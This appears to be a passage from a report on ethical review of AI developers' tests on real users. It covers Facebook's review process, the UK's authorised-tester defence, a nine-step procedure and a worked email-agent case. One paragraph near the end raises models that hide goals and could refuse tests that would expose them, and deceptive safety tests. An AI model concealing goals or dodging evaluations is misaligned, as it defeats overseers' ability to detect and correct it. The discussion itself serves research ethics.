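*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes the process two years later. An employee first took a proposal to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve routine work, such as testing the colour of a button. If a study concerned a particular group of people or a deeply personal subject, the lead sent it to five reviewers, who often asked other experts for advice. The research began only if the whole group agreed, so in effect any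 reviewer could block it.

That is a real power to refuse, but all five reviewers were Facebook employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*. Rey Junco, a professor of education quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You*, objected that "You need someone on that review board who can't get fired". The five included an expert in communications, who would be good at predicting which studies will look bad in the press. But bad press is not a reliable sign of harm, because a harmless study can look bad and journalists can miss a harmful one.

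The group also counted benefits to Facebook when it weighed a proposal. Facebook chose studies for full review mainly by subject, so a hidden comparison of two chatbots among all adult users would not obviously qualify, even if many users had deliberately chosen one of the two. A research lead could still refer it. Jackman gives no figures for how many studies the group refused or changed.

Others have designed reviews for online research too. Tsai (2015), in *Disrupting IRB*, describes an ethics framework and submission system that Microsoft Research built for people who study the web. *A New Standard of Scholarly and Ethical Review for Networked Data Research*, from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American research organisation, describes a grant programme with an additional stage of ethical review. The SSRC also planned a separate study of whether its protections worked,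 and AI developers could easily do the same.

Much less is public about who approves tests on users at AI laboratories. The best-known committees don't deal with this question. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for severe risks, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group advised the company's leaders on whether a dangerous model's safeguards were sufficient, and the leaders decided. The group considered what harm a model might do after release, so someone else would have to decide whether the company should use a customer's conversation to find out. University partners sometimes bring their own review, as Moore and colleagues did when they replayed the transcripts of people who had experienced delusions.

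### What embedded evaluators may see

In September 2026, developers promised to let outside evaluators into their companies. These evaluators look like a solution because they combine expertise with access. At OpenAI, four organisations may see training and evaluation data where their work requires it.

Users will gain if the evaluators find a dangerous model or a weak safeguard. But the evaluators' announced task is to assess models and defences, not to approve tests on behalf of the people whose data is used. They could confirm that a replay predicts failures accurately without asking whether those people had agreed to it.

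OpenAI could also have the evaluators pick 20 tests at random each year and check from the records whether the data came only from users whose settings allowed it and whether the company deleted the copies on time. This would take little extra work, and they would rarely need to read a conversation. If one test in ten broke its own conditions, a sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one such test. The evaluators would also need the right to report the breach to someone other than OpenAI.

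### Britain's authorised testers

In Britain, Parliament has given the government a say in one kind of test. Making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime there, even if the images are made by AI. A developer that prompts its model for such an image, to check that the model refuses, may commit the crime if the model produces one. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), this blocked companies from testing or put them at significant legal risk. They had the same problem with extreme pornography and with intimate images of people who have not consented.

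The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, contains a "technology testing defence". It lets the government authorise people or organisations to test whether a technology can produce such material, and gives them a defence to the relevant offences. When the technology news site DIGIT reported that the government had approved child safety charities and technology firms as testers, the government had only proposed the power to approve them.

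Ministers have to write the details into regulations. These can attach conditions to each authorisation and allow the government to suspend or withdraw it. They can also require testers to pay fees and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The memorandum doesn't list the conditions. An obvious one would be a ban on prompts that name or depict a real child.

The Act does not by itself authorise anyone to test. Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect, and the government must then choose the testers. Most provisions of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) start only on a date that ministers set. The law firm DWF, in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), reported on 3 July that only some had come into force.

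This arrangement takes the most important decision away from the developer. Parliament decides whether to exempt this kind of test from the criminal law, the government decides who can be trusted to run it, and the tester decides only how to work within the conditions. The same approach could suit other tests that are valuable but illegal, such as replays of conversations about HIV drugs in Europe.

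It has weaknesses as a model. The government can authorise its own officials, Parliament does not vote on individual authorisations, and the memorandum describes no independent check on these decisions. The process is also slow. More than five months passed between the government's amendment and the final Act, and the regulations come after that. This kind of public permission therefore suits tests that developers will need to repeat for years.

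### A procedure in nine steps

For most tests that break a norm without breaking the law, a company could use the following procedure.

1. The developer writes down the harm it wants to prevent, and which result would lead it to change, delay or withdraw the model.
2. It lists the alternatives it has tried, such as invented prompts, public data and volunteers, and explains why each falls short.
3. It calculates the smallest amount of data, or the smallest number of people, that would answer the question.
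4. It describes the worst likely outcome separately for users, for people mentioned in the data and for outsiders.
5. Independent reviewers approve the plan, change it or refuse it.
6. The developer follows a stop rule, which names the events that end the test at once and a person who can stop it at any hour.
7. The test has an end date, and so does the storage of the data. An extension needs a new approval.
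8. The developer tells the people affected what it did, on a date it has already set.
9. It repairs any harm, from a budget it set aside before the test began.

Reviewers consider alternatives before risks because if a harmless method works, there are no risks to weigh. They should see the plans for steps 6 to 9 before they approve the test, since whether it is acceptable may depend on how long it runs. If the developer changes its plan afterwards, as the Zurich team did, it has to go back to the reviewers.

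The reviewers should come from outside the company and serve fixed terms. The company should pay them the same whatever they decide and should not be able to dismiss them for refusing a test. Five reviewers would be enough if they included someone who builds AI tests, someone who knows the law and at least two users. A test that breaks the law remains illegal even if they approve it.

### An agent that answers email

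Suppose a company is about to release an agent that drafts replies to people's email and sends them once the user approves. The company worries that the agent will put private information in a message to the wrong person, such as blood test results in a reply to a plumber. It proposes to run the agent secretly on the mailboxes of 50,000 customers for a month. Software would search the drafts for such mistakes, and staff would read the drafts it flags.

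The company will postpone the release unless it can be 95% confident that the agent makes this mistake in fewer than one email in 20,000. The result would therefore affect the company's decision, so the proposal passes the first step.

It fails the second because the company hasn't asked for volunteers. The company has tried invented mailboxes, which were too tidy, and its employees' work mailboxes, which contain few blood tests. People receive the same email whether or not they know about the test, so the company gains nothing by hiding it. The reviewers reject the secret test and ask for a new plan with volunteers.

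The company must also justify the amount of data. If each customer receives 30 emails a day, its first plan covers 45 million. If the agent made no mistakes in 60,000 emails, the company could already be 95% confident that the agent met the limit. But if the agent's true rate were one mistake in 100,000 emails, which is five times better than the limit, it would have only a 55% chance of getting through 60,000 without a mistake, so nearly half the time the company would have searched people's mail and got an inconclusive result.

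With 300,000 emails, the company can allow up to eight mistakes and still be 95% confident, and the same agent would pass more than 99% of the time. Ten thousand volunteers would receive that many emails in a day. The company may need somewhat more, because one person's emails resemble each other, but the test is still about 150 times smaller than the original plan.

The volunteers face little risk, but the people who write to them have not agreed to the test. One volunteer's sister may have written about her own depression. The company can limit the intrusion by having staff read only the flagged passages and by leaving out work accounts, which could expose the employer's secrets. In Europe, the GDPR's restrictions on health data might still prevent the test. Outsiders could also suffer if the agent acted on what it read, such as by opening a link that cancels a dental appointment. So the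 company has to run the agent where it can't send messages or open links.

With these changes, the reviewers can approve the test where the law permits it. The test still overrides the confidentiality of the volunteers' correspondents, but only slightly, and it protects the same people from having their secrets sent to strangers. The company must stop the test at the ninth mistake, because the agent can no longer pass, or as soon as any message leaves the test system. The test runs for one day, and the company deletes the emails two weeks later. It tells the volunteers everything beforehand and publishes the result even if the agent fails. If a message leaves the test system, the company informs both the volunteer and the person whose information it contained, and pays for any loss.

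Other answers would have changed the decision. If the company planned to release the agent regardless of the results, the reviewers should refuse even the test on volunteers. If it wanted to know whether people notice a bad draft before they approve it, it could tell volunteers only that the drafts may contain mistakes it is studying, and explain the details afterwards. Volunteers who knew the purpose would read more carefully than usual. If the finished agent were going to send replies without approval, the reviewers should reject the limit, because with a million customers, one mistake in 20,000 emails would mean 1,500 disclosures a day.

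Some researchers think reviews of safety tests should also consider harm to the AI system. The review they propose, modelled loosely on research ethics boards, would watch for signs of distress in the model, let it object to some experiments and perhaps tell it afterwards that a frightening scenario was invented. One reason is that AI systems might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though nobody knows whether they do. Another is that developers may one day want to offer a model some benefit in return for admitting that it has hidden goals, and a model they have often deceived would have no reason to believe the offer. But complete honesty would ruin many safety tests, and a model with something to hide could refuse the tests that would expose it. A narrower promise, never to offer a model a deal the developer does not intend to keep, would interfere with fewer tests. The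 developer could also keep a record of its exceptions to honesty. Anthropic interviewed its own models about Fable's hidden safeguard before the launch, so some consultation is practical. But when harm to a person is clear and harm to a model is uncertain, reviewers should protect the person.

### The case against review boards

Delay is the most common complaint, and there is good evidence for it. Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 that getting approval for one observational study at 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. A developer that had to wait 286 days would either stop testing or test without seeking approval.

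Much of that delay came from having many boards judge the same study. A developer needs only one panel, which can concentrate on the few tests that break a norm. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests a year and 50 of them need full review. If five reviewers spend six hours each on every one of those 50, the reviews take 1,500 hours a year, which is less than one full-time employee works. The company could also require an answer within ten working days.

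Delay still matters if people are already using a dangerous model. If a test would help prevent six injuries a month, a two-week review may allow about three. The company can often prevent those injuries by restricting the model while it waits. Before release, the model can't injure the public, so delay means the company loses sales and users miss any benefits the model would have brought them.

The second complaint is that review turns into paperwork. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, submitted a plan for testing a fictitious surgical product to three commercial review boards. Two refused it, but one approved. A board that depends on fees from the companies whose studies it reviews has a reason to approve those studies, and a company that is refused can try another board. Once researchers have approval, they may also stop thinking about the ethics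 of the study.

A developer can reduce this danger by using one panel for several years, telling it about any earlier refusal, and letting outsiders check a sample of finished tests. It should also publish how many proposals the panel approved, changed and refused, much as Cranor and colleagues recommend for conferences. Outsiders should be suspicious if a panel has approved all 300 proposals it received, although the developer may have learned not to submit bad ones.

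The most serious criticism of review boards is that nobody has convincingly shown that they prevent harm. HHS has published material from a meeting on measuring their effectiveness, where speakers discussed accreditation, peer review and monitoring compliance after approval. Those methods can show that a board follows good procedures, but it is much harder to count any injuries it prevented.

The critics are right that there is no good evidence that review protects users, which is a reason to keep the procedure small. It is a weaker reason to let developers decide alone, because there is no good evidence that this protects users either. A large developer could help settle the question by randomly assigning borderline proposals to either a full review or a manager's approval. Outsiders who don't know which process was used could then judge the final plans. They could compare how many people's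 data each test used, how many plans switched to volunteers and how many users complained. If full review made no difference after 100 proposals, the company would have good reason to replace it.
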